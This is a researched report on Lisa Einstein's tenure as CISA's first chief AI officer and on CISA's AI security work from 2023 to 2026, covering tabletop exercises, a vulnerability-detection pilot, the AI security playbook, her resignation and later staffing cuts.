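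CISA used the exercise to prepare an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and agencies should work together in an emergency. It planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024. It later tested a draft in a second exercise, which also included infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

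It is hard to tell how useful the first exercise was. CISA published enthusiastic statements from ten of the companies that took part, several of which sell AI security products, but no assessment of how well the participants did. The exercise's clearest result was the draft playbook.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, led the exercise. Easterly opened it, an FBI official closed it, and Romans spoke to the press about it. Einstein may have facilitated the exercise in the usual sense, presenting the scenario and keeping the discussion moving, or Axios may only have meant that she helped organize it.

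### Testing whether AI could find software flaws

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA ran the trial of AI tools that the executive order required. It wanted to know whether products that used AI, including large language models, were better at detecting vulnerabilities than products without AI. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system.

CISA limited the trial so that it could finish on time. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the team chose a task where it could clearly measure accuracy, and a service CISA already provided. The team focused on newer kinds of AI products, such as those built on large language models, and considered only products available by the end of 2023.

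The team tried the tools during security assessments of other federal agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. On a real network, testers can see whether a tool is practical, but they don't know how many flaws it has missed. In a controlled environment, they can know in advance which flaws are there, so they can count both misses and false alarms.

The results were lukewarm. CISA found that AI was most useful as an addition to existing tools and should not replace them. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and brought little or no improvement. Some also behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to diagnose. That is a serious problem in security work, where an analyst needs to know whether a clean result means the software is safe or the tool has failed.

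These conclusions are plausible for the products of 2023, but outsiders cannot check them against the published summary, which omits the products' names and the number of flaws each one found. The phrase "in some cases" could mean one tool or most of them. The summary also has no findings about repairing flaws, although the executive order had asked for a trial of both detection and repair. CISA expected the tools to keep improving and said it would continue testing them.

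Einstein has a stronger claim to have led this project than either of the other two. Axios credits her with leading it, and FedScoop again describes her role as central. CISA wrote the report, and the department sent it to the White House on July 26, 2024, completing the last of the agency's one-time tasks under the order. Within days, CISA made Einstein its chief AI officer.

The technology soon proved more useful than the trial's cautious verdict had suggested. By July 2026, CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to search federal source code, and the model had already found multiple vulnerabilities, according to *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), which cited Reuters.

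## Chief AI officer, August 2024 to February 2025

CISA announced on August 1, 2024, that Einstein would be its first chief AI officer. She would be responsible for the agency's own use of AI and for helping infrastructure operators adopt it safely. According to CISA, Easterly called her "an inspirational leader" who had brought together colleagues from across the agency.

CISA's public inventory already listed a dozen uses of AI, according to FedScoop, many of them based on machine learning and language processing. One system handled technical signs of cyberattacks in real time and shared them with other agencies, while a related tool looked for personal information in the data to protect privacy.

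Axios reported that more banks, water systems and power companies were asking CISA how to add AI to their systems safely. AI might help a small security team sort through threat data or notice an intruder sooner. Einstein was to set up an office to work out how CISA and these companies could best use AI.

### Whether CISA had to create the post

Axios described CISA as one of the few agencies that did not have to appoint a chief AI officer, while Nextgov/FCW wrote that the 2023 AI executive order required agencies to create the role. Both can be right, because the requirement applied to the Department of Homeland Security as a whole and probably not to CISA, which is part of it.

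The detailed rules came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the head of each agency 60 days from March 28, 2024, to name a chief AI officer. It used a definition of "agency" from a federal statute, which covers "any executive department, military department, Government corporation" and various other bodies. Homeland Security is an executive department. The definition also includes any "other establishment in the executive branch", which a lawyer could perhaps argue covers CISA, but the more natural reading is that a department complies on behalf of its parts.

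The timing supports this reading, since the deadline was in late May and CISA would have been two months late if the rule had applied to it. Homeland Security already had a chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, who was also its chief information officer. By February 2024 he and the homeland security secretary had announced an "AI Corps" of 50 specialists to help the whole department. Einstein presented the CISA post as a choice, telling Axios that AI was important enough to the agency's mission to justify a senior position.

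The distinction also affects how much power she had. OMB's memo made chief AI officers responsible for keeping an inventory of AI uses, checking that they followed the rules, and deciding when to waive some safeguards for a particular use. In a large department, the officer also had to be vice-chair of a board of senior officials that governed AI. At Homeland Security, Hysen held those powers. Einstein's authority would have depended on what powers he and Easterly gave her, which CISA's announcement does not specify.

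### Her public statements

Einstein's published comments as chief AI officer were brief. When CISA announced her appointment, she said AI tools "could accelerate our progress" in making critical systems safer and more reliable. But she argued that the country would get these benefits and avoid harm from misuse only if everyone who built or used AI prioritized safety, security and trustworthiness.

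She went further in January 2025, telling Axios (2025) that neither the public nor infrastructure companies would accept AI if they couldn't trust that its makers had considered security. This is doubtful as a prediction about customers in general. People often buy insecure software because it is cheap or useful, which is one reason CISA was urging manufacturers to make their products secure by design. Her claim is more plausible for infrastructure operators. A water utility has good reason to be wary of software that could interfere with its pumps, even if its office staff use a chatbot.

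She also wanted to "empower every single person within CISA to understand their role within AI security", she told Axios when she was appointed. That was ambitious for an agency with about 3,400 employees, and she did not explain in the interview how she would do it or how to tell whether it had worked.

On October 9, 2024, she spoke on a panel called "Strengthening National Security Through AI" at Predict2024, a conference in Washington. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies published the speakers' names and photographs of the panel, but not what she said.

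### The AI security playbook

The main publication from her six months in the post was the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA had been preparing through its tabletop exercises. CISA released it on January 14, 2025, two weeks after its original target. It explains how companies can tell the government and one another about attacks on AI systems or flaws in them. These flaws can spread widely because many companies build products on a model that someone else developed. An attacker who exploits a flaw might take control of an AI agent.

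The playbook has two checklists, one for reporting an attack in progress and one for reporting a new vulnerability. It also covers less clear-cut situations, such as when a company notices suspicious behavior but doesn't yet know whether it has been attacked. CISA wrote it mainly for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff, and explained in it what the agency might do with the information it received.

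The AI company Scale AI hosted the second tabletop exercise in San Francisco in the fall of 2024. It simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial industry. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises, according to CISA. Contributors to the playbook included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Einstein's part in this is unclear. CISA credited the AI group of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative with leading the work, and its announcement quotes Easterly and people from five companies but does not mention Einstein. She promoted the playbook in public as chief AI officer, and Axios quoted her saying that it would help Americans "embrace fully the amazing potential of AI". Her position probably gave her some say in it, but neither CISA's announcement nor Axios credits her with writing it or running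 the second exercise.

Companies share information under the playbook voluntarily, so its usefulness depends on how much they are willing to disclose. Eric Wenger, a policy director at Cisco, told Axios that the exercises had helped by letting companies meet the officials who would handle their information. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but published it six days before President Trump took office, when Easterly and other senior officials were about to leave and Republican leaders in the Senate were calling for the agency to be abolished. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, said the company would keep sharing information even if the program ended.

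### Her resignation

Trump rescinded the 2023 AI executive order on January 20, 2025, and a few days later ordered officials to draw up an AI action plan. This did not abolish Einstein's post, which the 2023 order had probably never required. The chief AI officer role also survived in the rest of the government. In April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the 2024 memo but still required agencies to have a chief AI officer and kept the same definition of "agency".

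CISA had been hiring about five more people for Einstein's team, according to Nextgov/FCW, but the new administration's layoffs and hiring freeze stopped this. The team's size at the time is not public, but five more people would probably have made a big difference to an office that was only a few months old.

Although Einstein had worked at CISA since 2022, she was a probationary employee while she was chief AI officer. Federal workers are on probation for the first year or two of an appointment, when the government can dismiss them more easily. Moving to a different kind of appointment can start a new probationary period, and her promotion may have done so. In February 2025, the Trump administration was dismissing probationary workers across the government.

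She also had the option of a deferred resignation, in which employees agreed to resign at a later date and most could stop working right away while the government kept paying them until then. In the first round, pay could continue until the end of September 2025. Einstein turned the offer down, took some leave she had already scheduled, and resigned in February. She presumably gave up several months' pay, but she has not publicly explained her decision.

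Few of her colleagues took the first offer either. About 174 people at CISA had accepted it by March 28, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (June 2025), and about 600 accepted a second offer that spring.

WIRED was the first to report that Einstein had left. Several people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that she had resigned, but only one, who spoke anonymously, said that she had left of her own accord. The same person said that CISA had never placed her on administrative leave. CISA declined to discuss individual employees. Axios later also described her departure as a resignation, so there is little reason to doubt that she resigned. Her motives are less certain. She may have felt pressure to leave even if the choice was hers, because the hiring had stopped, the director who promoted her had gone, and she could have been dismissed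 more easily than most of her colleagues.

### What became of the post

When Nextgov/FCW asked in March 2025 what had happened to CISA's AI office, a spokesperson replied that the agency had "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" working on AI. The reply did not make clear whether the office still existed. An agency can do AI work without a central office, and Einstein had wanted every employee to take part in AI security. But a chief AI officer can set common rules and be an obvious contact for outside companies.

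CISA was also losing many of its experts. By June 2025 about 1,000 people had left, nearly a third of the workforce according to Axios, or 27 percent of the 3,732 positions the White House budget counted before the cuts. Almost all of the agency's senior officials had gone, as had the two people who ran its secure-by-design program. Bridget Bean, then CISA's executive director, said it still had "the right team in place". A year later, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the departures included many key experts in areas such as AI security.

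In May 2026, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had never replaced Einstein. It also reported that other agencies, but not CISA, had been among the first to get access to Mythos, which officials feared could make cyberattacks much more powerful. One industry source said that staff cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. A chief AI officer might have helped with this on AI, but the source was describing an agency-wide problem that one appointment would not have solved.

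CISA later gained access to Mythos and by July 2026 was using it to look for flaws in federal code. It also planned to hire more than 300 people, and Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that it was close to doing so. Axios' report is from May, and it is unclear whether the chief AI officer post was still vacant in December 2026. If it was, CISA was probably not breaking OMB's rules, because they require the department, rather than CISA, to have such an officer.

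### CISA's role in AI security since she left

In mid-2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gave CISA a substantial role on paper. The order created a process for the government to request early access to the most advanced AI models and test them for security risks. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency share responsibility for designing the classified tests.

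CISA also has to help other agencies defend their networks with AI and make security tools more available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is close to the second half of Einstein's old job. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, told a conference that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would "see us all over" it. He promised to give federal agencies new instructions and to help the Treasury build a clearinghouse for software flaws.

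Other work has moved slowly. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a center where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI systems, much as the playbook had encouraged. In February 2026, Andersen said that discussions were continuing but could not say when the center would be finished, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

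CISA has also been absent from a White House task force, the most visible part of the government's AI security effort. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be contributing privately, and it still has its duties under the executive order. But one of its main jobs is persuading private companies to cooperate, which is harder without a public role.

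In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, which had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for November 19. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA had by then scaled back its help to infrastructure operators.

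Axios noted that some experts had questioned how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. Einstein's six months in the post were too short to show whether a chief AI officer would have made the agency more effective, and so many others left around the same time that nobody can isolate the effect of her departure.

### Her later affiliations

It is not clear where Einstein has worked since leaving CISA. The CNAS and French-American Foundation biographies both describe her time there in the past tense. Both also mention that she advises research at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which she was already doing part-time while she was chief AI officer. Neither biography has a date or names a new employer.
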